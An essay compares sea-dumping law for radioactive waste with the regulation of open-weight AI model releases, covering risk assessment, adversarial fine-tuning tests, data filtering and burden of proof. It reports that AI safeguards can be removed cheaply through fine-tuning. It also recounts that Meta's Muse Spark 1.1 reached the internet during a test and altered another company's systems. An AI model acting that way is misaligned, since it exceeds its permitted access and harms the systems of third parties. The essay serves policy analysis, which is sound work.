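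The concentration limit and the assumed tonnage together capped the radioactivity that could enter an ocean basin each year. But the definition covered only what was too dangerous to dump. It did not set how much of a person's permitted dose could come from dumping rather than from other sources, such as power stations and research centres. Proposals for dumping's share ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 millisieverts a year. The experts set no figure, mainly because governments had never agreed on how to divide the permitted dose among sources.

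### Why two expert panels did not settle the question

When the parties suspended radioactive dumping in 1983, they asked a panel of scientists to review its safety. In 1985 the panel reported that, under accepted principles of radiation protection, it found no scientific or technical grounds for treating dumping differently from other ways of disposing of the waste. Van Dyke reports in *Ocean Disposal of Nuclear Wastes* that the panel expected past dumping in the Northeast Atlantic to cause 1,000 deaths or cases of severe harm over the next 10,000 years. Each further year of dumping at the 1978 to 1982 average rate would add 100. The panel expected natural radiation to cause 2 billion cases over the same period.

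In the same year, the NEA judged the site suitable for five more years of dumping at up to ten times that average rate. If harm rises in proportion to the amount dumped, the panel's figures imply that using the full allowance would have added about 5,000 cases, five times as many as from all previous dumping. The yearly dose to any one person would still have been small. Whether 5,000 cases spread over 10,000 years are acceptable depends partly on how much harm the alternatives would cause, and on whether people alive now may impose that risk on others.

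Van Dyke, a law professor in Hawaii, pointed out that most of the people harmed would get no benefit from the electricity that produced the waste. An earlier official British review, by a four-member committee under Fred Holliday of Durham University, put the largest individual dose at 0.8 microsieverts but also noted that the people at risk might live in a distant community with no stake in Britain's nuclear programme. The committee advised Britain not to dump until the international reviews were complete.

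The parties generally agreed in 1985 that the panel had shown neither that dumping was dangerous nor that it was harmless. Their reasons are in *Resolution LDC.21(9) Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea* of the London Dumping Convention, as the treaty was formerly called. They noted that the panel admitted to gaps in the science and that nobody had compared dumping with disposal on land. They also accepted the panel's remark that social factors might in the end outweigh technical ones. This doesn't contradict the panel's main finding that the same principles should apply to land and sea, because that finding didn't show that the sea is the better place for the waste.

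The parties extended the suspension and asked for more studies, including one on whether anyone could prove that dumping would do no harm. This was a much harder test than the panel had applied. No one can pass it with a dose model, because radiation protection assumes that even a very small dose carries some risk.

In 1986 the parties to the London Convention set up an intergovernmental panel with one group for science and another for legal, political, economic and social questions. It finished in the summer of 1993. Sjoblom and Linsley, who were IAEA staff, blame the scientific group's failure largely on members who would not move from entrenched positions. The group's conclusions were so ambiguous that governments on both sides quoted them. Yet according to Sjoblom and Linsley, none of the technical evidence in seven years of meetings pointed to significant radiological harm from properly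 conducted dumping of solid low-level waste. The other group described a trend in international law towards first restricting radioactive dumping and then banning it. The parties took note of the panel's conclusions and options in a resolution, and voted for a ban in November 1993.

Critics could also object that the experts had a stake in the answer. Britain dumped most of the waste in the Northeast Atlantic, and a British team calculated how fast it would leak. France's atomic energy commission employed the French modellers. The IAEA, which exists partly to promote nuclear power, wrote several of the scientific panel's background papers. None of this makes the estimates wrong, and Holliday's committee, which advised against further dumping, reached a similarly low figure. But the interested institutions chose what to calculate, and for years they studied doses to people in much more detail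 than doses to wildlife or the risks of disposal on land.

Japan's experience shows that a cautious risk assessment can still fail to persuade. In the 1970s Japan planned to dump drums of radioactive waste in the Pacific about 560 miles southeast of Tokyo, starting with a trial of 5,000 to 10,000 drums. Its assessment was meant to exaggerate the dose, so it assumed that every drum would release everything on reaching the bottom, that nothing would stick to the sediment and that deep water would rise quickly. Reviewers for the South Pacific's regional environment programme found no significant safety problem but criticised Japan for not comparing dumping with the alternatives. Van Dyke reports that even scientists who generally supported dumping criticised the assessment, and he considers their criticism one reason Japan shelved the plan.

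### The same chain for an open-weight model

An assessor can divide the risk of a model release into similar steps. The table lists them beside the steps for dumped waste and shows how well assessors can currently measure each one.

| Dumped waste | Released weights | What researchers can measure for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and type of radioactivity | What the model can do | A lot, through benchmarks and expert tests, though mostly on the unaltered model |
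| Dispersal through the ocean | Who can get and run it | Downloads and hardware costs, but not most uses |
| Container failure and leaching | Loss of safeguards | How much further training it takes to remove them |
| Dilution, burial and decay | Existing defences, such as software repairs or checks on orders for dangerous biological materials | Some defences separately, but rarely how they hold up against a particular model |
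| Dose and risk | Harm to people | Some common abuses, and very little on rare disasters |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on several of these steps. When it was written, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Download counts do not show how many people use a model or what they use it for.

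Safeguards are the weakest part of the chain. Developers often put filters around a model to block dangerous questions and answers, but anyone running their own copy can switch the filters off. Safeguards inside the weights take some work to remove, but people have done it on a large scale. Casper and colleagues found thousands of open text models that users had fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

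Harm is easiest to document when it is already common. Altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. But there are no past cases of an AI-assisted pathogen from which to estimate a rate. An assessor can test whether a model gives useful help with a task, but still has to guess how many people would try it, how many would fail for other reasons and how often the authorities would stop them. Multiplying these guesses gives a number that looks like a dose estimate but is based on much less evidence.

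### What developers test before release

OpenAI ran the best-known worst-case test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers assumed that a capable adversary would get the weights, and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in two fields. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it on hacking competitions in which a program has to break into a practice system. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed models.

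The altered gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "high" danger level. It might have slightly raised what open models could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier in either field. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This comes much closer to a dose assessment than testing the model as shipped would, because it accounts for what other people will do to the weights. But OpenAI tested its own product against its own threshold, so the objection about interested experts applies here too. It also tested only what its own team could achieve with the methods and tools of mid-2025, and a stronger training method or better tools could change the result after release.

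When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. A test in October 2026 showed that GLM 5.3, a newer model, could turn Firefox repairs into working attacks, but its weights were already public. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to release openly, so one company can publish what another would consider too dangerous. They note that Meta released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

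Casper and colleagues recommend a limited trial, in which developers give a small group access and watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Japan planned a similar trial with its experimental batch of drums, but those drums would have stayed on the seabed whatever the experiment showed. Staged access is a better safeguard for models than it was for waste, because a developer who runs the trial on its own servers can end it and keep the weights private.

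### Building safeguards into the weights

Developers would have less to worry about if a model could resist retraining as a drum resists corrosion. Researchers have worked on such tamper-resistant training for several years, with modest results. They often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attack these defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and many standard safeguards fail within dozens. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

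Even a large improvement in safeguards might not be enough, because Casper and colleagues estimate that several thousand steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how big. An assessor should therefore assume that a model's safeguards fail on the first day, as Japan assumed of its drums. That assumption exaggerated how quickly the drums would fail, but it is fairly realistic for a popular model.

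Filtering the training data is more promising because information left out of training can't be extracted from the model later. Developers remove material on a dangerous subject before the main training begins. In several studies, this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and the reduction survived much more fine-tuning than ordinary safeguards do. One filtering system used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien, who led that study, is also an author of the review, but the review also reports failures, such as OpenAI's finding that its own filtering had little effect on gpt-oss.

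The difference may lie in what developers try to remove and how thoroughly they remove it. Filtering seems to work for whole areas of science but not for narrow scientific topics or habits such as rudeness. It is unclear whether filtering can help with hacking, because people who defend computer systems need most of the same knowledge.

Tools also weaken filtering. In O'Brien's experiments, a model whose training data had been filtered to remove material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a relevant textbook or paper. A model with web access can search for such documents itself. Just as a layperson searches less well than an expert, a filtered model may search less well than one trained in the subject. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

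The biggest difference between assessing dumped radioactive waste and assessing a released AI model is how predictably the hazard changes. The drums on the Atlantic seabed hold a known amount of radioactivity, which changes along known decay chains. Scientists disagreed about sediment and currents, but they could calculate how the radioactivity would change. A released model's abilities can grow through fine-tuning, better tools or more computing power per question, and no one can forecast that growth the way physicists forecast the build-up of americium. Even if a dose model were wrong by a factor of thirteen, people's exposure could still be well below the limit. AI assessors have neither an agreed unit of harm nor a known margin of safety, so an error of that size could matter a great deal.

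An assessment of a model needs an expiry date because it can support a decision to release it now, given today's tools, but can't establish what the same weights will be able to do in five years. The harm may also shrink as defences improve, and an assessor should lower the estimate of harm when there is evidence that the defences will be ready in time.

### Judging a release by the risk it adds

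Many supporters of open release argue that regulators should look only at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do. If a search engine or an older open model gives the same dangerous help, blocking a new model protects nobody and deprives its users of the benefits. The argument corrects the mistake of testing a model without a baseline. A test that shows a model answering dangerous questions proves little unless the testers also find out how well people do without it. Researchers can measure the difference by giving the same task to people with and without the model.

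OpenAI used this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with open models already in circulation. The 1985 panel similarly compared 100 extra cancer cases per year of dumping with 2 billion from natural radiation. That comparison shows how little dumping would change the world's total cancer risk, but it is a poor guide to whether dumping is justified, because almost any single source of pollution looks negligible beside 2 billion cases.

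The main weakness of judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 5% over the best open model already available. If each new model adds the full 5% and then becomes the baseline for the next, the risk almost doubles after fourteen releases, even though each release met the limit. With several companies publishing a few models a year, this could take less than two years.

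The IAEA partly avoided this problem by calculating from a fixed dose and assuming 1,000 years of dumping, so that one year's waste could not raise the limit for the next. An AI regulator could similarly compare each release with what people could do on a fixed date, and move the date only when there is evidence that defences have caught up. Developers would object that a fixed baseline ignores models already in circulation, including foreign ones that the regulator could not stop. Refusing a model that matches a freely available one does achieve very little, so the regulator needs both comparisons. Comparing a new model with those already available shows what a refusal would prevent, while comparing it with the fixed baseline shows how much more people can do in total and whether society needs stronger defences or a stricter rule for the next release.

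## Choosing what is banned, what is allowed and who must prove safety

Assessments of delayed harm usually leave gaps, so a rule needs a default for when the evidence is incomplete. The dumping Convention as first written let officials license a waste that nobody had studied, but the Protocol requires them to refuse it.

### The black list, the grey list and everything else

Article IV of the Convention, in the text kept by the IEA Database Project, sorts all waste into three groups. Annex I, the black list, contains the substances that nobody may dump, including mercury, cadmium, crude oil, floating plastics, weapons materials and organohalogens, a family of compounds that includes many long-lived pesticides. High-level radioactive waste was on the list from the start. Most of these substances are exempt if the sea quickly makes them harmless, or if they are only traces in something else,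 such as dredged mud.

Annex II, the grey list, covers waste with "significant amounts" of substances such as arsenic, lead, copper, zinc and cyanides, along with scrap metal that could snag fishing nets. Dumping any of it requires a special permit, which a national authority grants on a specific application. Everything else needs only a general permit. Before granting either permit, the authority must consider the factors in Annex III, such as toxicity, currents at the site and the practicality of disposal on land. But the annex doesn't specify which findings require the authority to refuse a permit.

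The weakness is in the third group. Article IV prohibits all dumping except as it specifies, and one exception allows "all other wastes or matter" to be dumped with a general permit. Suppose a factory starts producing a by-product that nobody has studied. It is on neither list, because the lists name only substances that already worried someone. The authority should consider whether it knows enough to judge the effects, but it can issue the permit even if it doesn't. Governments that want a worldwide ban have to collect evidence and persuade the other parties to amend the list, and the factory can keep dumping while they do.

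In 1993 the parties closed much of this gap by banning the dumping of industrial waste as a category from the start of 1996. They defined it as waste from manufacturing or processing, whatever it contains, and exempted six types, including dredged material, sewage sludge and fish waste. For industrial waste, the Convention now lists what may be dumped instead of what may not. The Protocol applied the same method to all waste.

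### How the burden of proof moved

In the early 1980s, governments that dumped radioactive waste expected critics to show that the dumping was harmful. According to Hansard (1983), the British government defended further dumping by citing a conclusion that there was no evidence its practices were harmful. The government also said the parties' call for a suspension was not based on scientific evidence.

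Two years later, the London Dumping Convention parties asked for studies of whether anyone could prove that dumping radioactive waste "will not harm human life and/or cause significant damage to the marine environment". They did so even though an expert panel had just found no scientific grounds for singling out sea disposal. Britain saw the lack of evidence of harm as a reason to continue, but the new question implied that dumping should stop unless someone could prove it safe. The same incomplete evidence could therefore support either policy, depending on which side had to prove its case.

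The parties never wrote the 1985 test into either treaty, and adopted a milder approach instead. In IMO's *Resolution LDC.40(13)*, from 1990, they noted that the system had moved away from assumptions about how much waste the oceans could absorb, and towards precaution and prevention. Under a 1991 resolution, reprinted in the Parliament of Australia's *Selected Statements of the Precautionary Principle/Approach* (1999), parties must take preventive measures when there is "reason to believe" that something put into the sea is "likely to cause harm", even if they have "no conclusive evidence to prove a causal relation between inputs and their effects". Article 3 of the Protocol repeats this almost word for word and makes it a treaty obligation.

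This means a regulator needs less proof, but still needs some. NASCO (1997), an organisation for the conservation of Atlantic salmon, quotes the lawyer Daniel Bodansky, who asks how much evidence of harm is enough to justify precaution. Agreements differ on this. The 1992 convention for the Northeast Atlantic requires only reasonable grounds for concern that a substance may bring about hazards. The climate convention of the same year refers to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and adds that measures should be cost-effective.

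An AI model with a 1% chance of helping someone cause a mass-casualty attack is not "likely" to cause that harm in the ordinary sense of the word, so a regulator using the London wording might have no grounds to act. The Northeast Atlantic wording would cover the model, but also many trivial worries. The climate wording fits best because it refers to the severity and permanence of the damage and does not require it to be probable.

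Precaution doesn't by itself move the burden of proof to the person who wants to act. The UN's Caribbean Environment Programme treats shifting the burden as a further step governments may take. Its example is the Prior Justification Procedure of the Oslo Convention, an earlier treaty on dumping in the Northeast Atlantic. The Protocol took that step with its reverse list.

### What the Protocol still allows

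Article 4 of the Protocol, in the text that the British government published in 2016, tells parties to prohibit the dumping of everything except the materials in Annex 1. The list originally had seven entries. The parties later added carbon dioxide, and in IMO's *Resolution LP.6(17)* (2022) they removed sewage sludge. A renumbered text in IMO's *London Convention and London Protocol* (2024) leaves seven:

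- dredged material
- fish waste and material from industrial fish processing
- vessels, platforms and other man-made structures at sea
- inert, inorganic geological material
- organic material of natural origin
- bulky items made mainly of iron, steel, concrete and similar materials, if they come from places such as small islands that have no other practicable way to dispose of them
- carbon dioxide streams from carbon capture

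Authorities could let existing sewage sludge permits run until they expired, but not beyond 31 May 2027. IMO's *Dumping of sewage sludge* (2022) presents the change as a worldwide ban, although a state that belongs only to the Convention can still issue such permits.

According to the list's heading, these materials "may be considered for dumping", so being on it only allows someone to apply. The factory with the unstudied by-product now cannot apply, and nobody has to prove that the by-product is dangerous. The drawback is that harmless materials stay banned until the parties agree to add them. This is tolerable for waste, because hardly anyone wants to put new things on the seabed and most waste can go somewhere else. It would be a much bigger drawback for models, because people publish large numbers of them and most are harmless.

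### What an applicant has to show

Annex 2 sets out how an authority must assess an application. A port might, for example, want to deepen its channel and drop two million tonnes of mud at sea, some of it containing mercury from a factory upriver.

The assessment starts with prevention. The applicant looks at where the waste comes from and whether it could produce less waste or make the waste cleaner. For dredged mud, the aim is to find and control the source of contamination, so the port and the authorities would trace the mercury to the factory. If the audit finds ways to prevent waste, the port must adopt a plan with specific targets, and the authority must hold the port to that plan when it grants or renews the permit.

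The next step is to consider alternatives to dumping. Annex 2 ranks re-use first, then recycling, destruction of the hazardous parts, treatment, and finally disposal on land, in the air or in water. The port could re-use clean sand from the channel to rebuild a beach, for example. The authority must refuse the permit if the port could re-use, recycle or treat the material without undue risk or disproportionate cost.

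The port must then describe the mud in detail, including its origin, composition, toxicity and persistence, and whether its contents build up in living things. Under the Protocol, the port may not dump the mud if the description is too poor for anyone to assess the effects. The Convention only requires the authority to consider whether the science is adequate.

For the most worrying substances, each country keeps an "action list" with an upper level and, if it wishes, a lower one. If a country set its levels for mercury at 0.3 and 3 milligrams per kilogram, mud below 0.3 would be of little concern. A port couldn't dump mud above 3 unless it first made the mud acceptable, and anything in between would need further assessment.

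To choose a site, the authority needs to know about the water and seabed, nearby beaches and fisheries, the amounts of each substance already moving through the area, and whether the operation is practical. This information goes into an "impact hypothesis", a short statement of the expected effects. For the port, the hypothesis might be that mercury in mussels five kilometres away will rise by no more than 10%. The authority also compares dumping with the other options on health, environmental harm, accidents, economics and the loss of future uses. If it lacks the information to predict an option's effects, it should drop that option. If it finds dumping worse than another option, it should refuse the permit.

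Compliance monitoring checks whether the port is following the permit, and field monitoring checks whether the impact hypothesis was right. The authority should issue a permit only after it has finished the assessment and decided on the monitoring. The permit names the material, the site, the method and the reporting duties. The authority reviews it regularly and can change or revoke it.

### The same steps for an invented model

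Suppose a company offers customers a large general-purpose model called Heron through its own servers and wants to publish the weights.

The prevention audit has a good counterpart for AI models, but it comes too late. A regulator would ask whether Heron needed to learn virology in such detail, or whether the company could have filtered it out of the training data. By the time the company applies to publish, training is over and starting again would be very expensive. Under Annex 2, regulators can usefully examine a factory's production process because the factory will go on producing waste. A model is trained only once, so a developer that intends to publish should show the regulator its data plan before training begins.

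Heron is already available through one alternative to release, and Özcan and colleagues describe two more. A developer can let vetted researchers download the weights, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with health records. It can also offer a "sandbox", where researchers experiment with the model without holding the weights. But if a regulator applied Annex 2 literally, it would refuse nearly every release, because a developer can almost always keep the model on its own servers. The port only wants to get rid of its mud, so any safe destination will do, but Heron's users may need a copy that works offline or one that no foreign company can switch off. An alternative should count against release only if it meets most of those needs at a reasonable cost. For example, the company could publish a smaller model for offline use and keep Heron on its own servers.

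Characterization means testing what other people could turn Heron into. If the company has tested only the version with safeguards, it hasn't characterized what it plans to release. Suppose the company removes the safeguards, trains the model further on biology and gives it to volunteers without laboratory experience. Such volunteers got 25% of a set of laboratory planning tasks right with the tools available on the regulator's fixed baseline date. They get 33% right with the best open model now in circulation and 37% with the altered Heron.

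A regulator can use these results directly in an action list. If its lower and upper levels are gains of 5 and 20 percentage points over the fixed baseline, Heron's gain of 12 puts it in the middle group, which needs a closer look. Heron's gain over existing open models is only 4 points, so refusing its release would prevent less harm than the 12-point gain suggests. Setting the levels would be difficult because toxicologists can test mercury's effects on mussels, but nobody has agreed how many points on a planning test correspond to how much danger.

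Choosing a dump site has no counterpart in a model release, since the weights go everywhere at once. The closest substitute is choosing when to release. A developer can wait until defences are stronger, much as a port can keep its mud away from a spawning ground. If Heron is unusually good at finding software flaws, the company could first use it to find and fix flaws in common programs, then publish the weights only after most users have installed the fixes.

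Heron's impact hypothesis should be specific enough for events to prove it wrong. The company might predict, for example, that no outside team will raise the volunteers' score above 45% within a year. The comparison of options also applies to Heron, including the item about future uses. For dumping, that item covers the possibility that waste will spoil an area for fishing or mining. For Heron, it means that the company can still publish the model after hosting it, but can't withhold it after publishing it.

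The regulator can easily check compliance by comparing the published file with the one the company tested. Field monitoring would consist of counting altered versions, repeating the tests as tools improve and collecting reports of misuse. It would be incomplete because nobody can see what people do with a private copy.

The permit is the part of dumping law that most clearly fails to carry over to AI releases. The port's mud goes out in hundreds of loads over many months, and if the mussels contain too much mercury, the authority can stop the next load. Heron goes out in a single upload, so a regulator has to finish its reviews before publication. It could allow 40 laboratories vetted access to Heron for six months, order new tests at the end with the best tools then available, and only then decide about the public release. Even this stage carries some risk, because a laboratory could leak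 its copy, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

### Which default applies to open weights now

In the United States, developers may publish weights without government permission. According to a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a trade group for smaller technology companies. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily check whether the exclusion still holds. That same month, Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*,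 still treated a ban on open weights as hypothetical and asked whether anyone could implement it.

If MacCarthy is right about the exclusion, the American default is to review closed models, which a company can withdraw, but not models with published weights, which nobody can withdraw. This is the reverse of what irreversibility would suggest. The Lawfare analysis describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic take down its two most advanced models, which were back on 1 July. An order could not have taken down published weights in the same way.

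MacCarthy thinks banning open models is a terrible idea but wants open and closed models to face the same tests. MacCarthy's example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test because a testing company had misconfigured the system, and then altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from testing just because Meta will give it away.

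The European Union regulates open models more than the United States does, but it doesn't require permission to publish them. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to inform the companies that build on their models. Models with a free and open-source licence and public weights are exempt from these two duties, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are so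 hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand.

The Act also gives the European Commission the power, from August 2026, to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This works for a hosted model, but not for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The Commission could make the developer delete the official copy and perhaps stop companies from offering the model in Europe, but the downloaded copies would remain. The idea of recall comes from product safety law, where manufacturers can usually get their products back.

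China's main rules for generative AI date from 2023. According to Özcan and colleagues, they apply to open and closed models alike, but deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing for dangerous abilities. The rules regulate services offered to the public in China, so publishing a model file needs no licence under them. In mid-2025 some people speculated that the government might restrict open releases to protect strategic technology, but Chinese companies were still publishing leading models in late 2026, including Kimi K3.1 Pro.

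All three defaults resemble the Convention's third group more than the Protocol's reverse list. A developer may publish a model unless an official has a specific reason to object, and in most cases no official has examined it. The European threshold improves on the black list in one respect, because it depends on the scale of training rather than a list of known dangers. A large model with an unforeseen ability therefore still has to be tested. But like any size threshold, it can miss small biological models.

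### Tiered release or extraordinary evidence

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would remain open to everyone. A model that exceeded a set danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to vetted users or into a sandbox, and some future models might not qualify for any form of open release. Government AI safety institutes would write the thresholds and tests. Developers would submit a "safety case", a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence.

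Their main reason is that companies now decide for themselves and reach inconsistent results. In 2025 Anthropic kept its Opus 4 model closed and warned that it might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an update of its R1 model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The case shows that one company's caution achieves little if another company publishes a comparable model. It doesn't prove that R1 was equally hazardous because, as Özcan and colleagues concede, general benchmarks don't measure the danger that worried Anthropic.

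The opposing view starts from a presumption in favour of publication. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that a government should block a release only with clear evidence of both added danger and a benefit from blocking it. The release must make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with closed models and other available tools, and blocking it must meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving the download to another country. Where that evidence is lacking, the essay would divide duties among the people who control each stage. Developers would test their models, hosting sites would check files, and companies that build products would limit what a model can do without human approval. By July 2026, Drupal's founder had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed the catastrophic threshold, but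 expected one to do so eventually.

The second condition is sound, and dumping law has a similar rule. Article 3 of the Protocol requires parties not to shift damage from one part of the environment to another, so a ban fails if it only sends the waste elsewhere. The first condition is flawed because it counts closed models among the tools that people already have. If someone asks a hosted model for help with a pathogen, the provider can close their account or fix the weakness that let the request through. That protection disappears when the same ability becomes downloadable, yet under the essay's test the release might seem to add nothing. It would be better to compare the release with tools that nobody can take away.

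A small calculation shows what the two sides really disagree about. Let B be the benefit that the public loses if a release waits six months for more tests. Let p be the chance that the tests reveal a serious danger, H the harm that the model would then do, and q the share of that harm that withholding it would actually prevent. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × q × H > B

Suppose B is €10 million, p is 1% and H is €5 billion. If withholding the model would prevent 30% of the harm (q), the left side is €15 million and waiting is worth it. If a foreign rival is about to publish an equally capable model, q might fall to 10%. The left side would then be €5 million, and the regulator should allow the release. These figures are invented, and in reality H is the hardest to estimate. But the result can depend as much on q, and therefore on competitors and international agreement, as on the model itself.

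The two proposals are similar in that both require testing. dri.es also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good and supports mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The proposals still differ on what to do when tests are inconclusive. A presumption of openness works reasonably well for ordinary models, since mistakes are small and later models can correct them. It works badly above a capability threshold, because the government would need clear evidence of catastrophic potential before a model is published, and the most convincing evidence might come only from what people do with it afterwards. The tiered approach is the better default for these models.

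### Can anyone prove a general-purpose model harmless?

The obvious objection to any such default is that a developer can't prove a negative. A general-purpose model can do millions of things, and no set of tests covers them all. An essay on dri.es draws a related contrast with medicines. A regulator approves a drug for particular uses, so it knows what to test for, while a model has no fixed list of uses. The essay offers cars as a better comparison, since governments set safety standards, manufacturers certify that they meet them, and drivers need a licence.

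The objection would defeat a rule modelled on the question of 1985, because no developer could prove that a useful model will not harm anyone. A compiler or a chemistry textbook would fail the same test. Under the Protocol's permit assessment, the port has to describe its mud well enough for others to assess, make reasonably cautious assumptions, and show that dumping compares well with the alternatives. It doesn't have to prove that the mud is harmless. Authorities have licensed hundreds of millions of tonnes of dredged material a year on roughly this basis, some of it contaminated. A developer can meet the same kind of standard with worst-case tests on a few named dangers and an honest comparison of release with hosted access.

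The comparison with cars also has a problem, because most rules for cars take effect after the sale, when the police can stop a drunk driver and a manufacturer can recall a faulty brake. Someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital will not apply for a licence. Rules for product builders are worth having, because most people use AI through products, but they do little about people who avoid those products. MacCarthy mentions a researcher who asked an open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that no rule about products prevented the model from giving instructions, but the answer alone doesn't show that they would work, which is why regulators need proper tests.

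A better version of the objection is that caution also causes harm. *Climate Governance under the London Convention and Protocol* (2025), from the Sabin Center, a climate law institute at Columbia University, makes this argument about the dumping treaties themselves. When companies and scientists proposed using the ocean to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the treaty parties looked mainly at the risks to the sea and concluded that precaution required restrictions. The paper replies that climate change is damaging the sea too, so a precautionary regulator must also count the risk of doing nothing. Recent opinions from international courts, though only advisory, support its view that states must act against that damage.

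Withholding an open model may deprive security teams of a tool for finding flaws, or leave a country dependent on a few foreign suppliers. These losses are hard to see because nobody reports the repairs that volunteers would have made with the model. If the developer bears the whole burden of proof indefinitely, an overcautious regulator can keep asking for more studies, much as the parties to the London Convention did with radioactive waste after 1985.

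One remedy is to shift the burden of proof from the developer to the regulator during the process. The developer of a highly capable model would have to submit results from the agreed tests before publishing it. The regulator would then have a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, to allow the release or explain which result justified a refusal and which alternative would serve the users. A refusal would lapse after six months unless the regulator renewed it on new evidence. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months to a year, so a longer refusal would often no longer prevent the danger, because someone else would probably have published an equally capable model.

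## Getting the countries that dump to agree to stop

A government that blocks a release gains little if a company abroad publishes an equally capable model, so a rule on releases depends on what other governments do. States that wanted to end radioactive dumping had a similar problem, because they could forbid it only in their own waters and most European waste went into the open Atlantic under permits that the London Convention allowed. Western Europe's ships stopped dumping around the time of a non-binding vote in 1983, although a binding ban did not follow until 1993.

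### From regional bans to a worldwide one

Sjoblom and Linsley list regional bans on radioactive dumping in the Baltic (1974), the Mediterranean (1976), parts of the South Pacific (1985) and Southeast Pacific (1989), and the Black Sea (1992). Their inventory of past dumping includes sites in the Atlantic, Pacific and Arctic but none in the Baltic, the Mediterranean or the Black Sea, so governments there probably gave up very little by agreeing to the bans.

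Agreement was harder to reach where ships were dumping. According to Parmentier, the nuclear industry kept the Oslo Convention, the 1972 dumping treaty for the Northeast Atlantic, from covering radioactive waste, although Europe's main radioactive dumpsite lay inside the treaty's area. Dumping there was increasing. In the summer of 1982, four ships dropped about 10,000 tonnes of waste containing nearly 130,000 curies (about 4.8 petabecquerels) of radioactivity, the largest official operation there up to that point.

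At the parties' 1983 meeting, Spain proposed suspending all radioactive dumping while experts reviewed its safety. Nineteen governments voted for the resolution. Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa, Switzerland and the United States voted against, while Brazil, France, Greece, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. The resolution had no legal force, so its opponents could still have dumped radioactive waste that summer.

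The annual dumping of radioactive waste at sea didn't go ahead in 1983, largely because the ships had no crews. Greenpeace persuaded Britain's National Union of Seamen to boycott the dumping, and an international federation of transport unions called for the same elsewhere in Europe. The organisers cancelled the operation, making 1983 the first year of the nuclear age with no officially acknowledged dumping. This account comes from Parmentier, who worked for Greenpeace and has an interest in crediting the campaign. But the vote to suspend dumping doesn't by itself explain why Britain, which had opposed it and defended further dumping, stopped that same year.

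In 1985 Spain proposed extending the suspension until further studies were complete. By Parmentier's count, the parties to the London Dumping Convention agreed by 26 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions, although their expert panel had found no scientific reason to single out disposal at sea. In the resolution's preamble, the parties noted growing public concern, particularly among people who lived near present or potential dumpsites.

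The extension had no end date and didn't specify which findings would allow dumping to restart. Shortly before the parties' 1992 meeting, ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities, warned that dumping might resume as soon as the next panel submitted its report. ICSF listed Japan, Taiwan, France, Britain and the United States as still interested in dumping.

On 12 November 1993, 37 governments voted for a permanent ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea, and none voted against. Wilkie's *Sea dumping of radioactive waste banned* (1993) reports that Britain, France, Belgium, Russia and China abstained. Any party could opt out by declaring within 100 days that it did not accept the decision. Britain had asked for a right to leave the ban after 15 years, and Russia had offered to comply from 1995. The parties rejected both proposals but agreed to review radioactive dumping within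 25 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans*.

The table compares five governments' votes with the radioactivity they had dumped, using Sjoblom and Linsley's figures.

| Government | Radioactivity dumped (PBq) | 1983 suspension | 1993 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 90.9, mostly in secret | Abstained | Abstained |
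| Britain | 35.1 | Against | Abstained |
| United States | 3.5 | Against | For |
| France | 0.35 | Abstained | Abstained |
| Japan | 0.015 | Against | For |

Britain, France, Belgium and China later accepted the ban. Russia opted out and did not accept it until much later.

### Why the dumpers gave way

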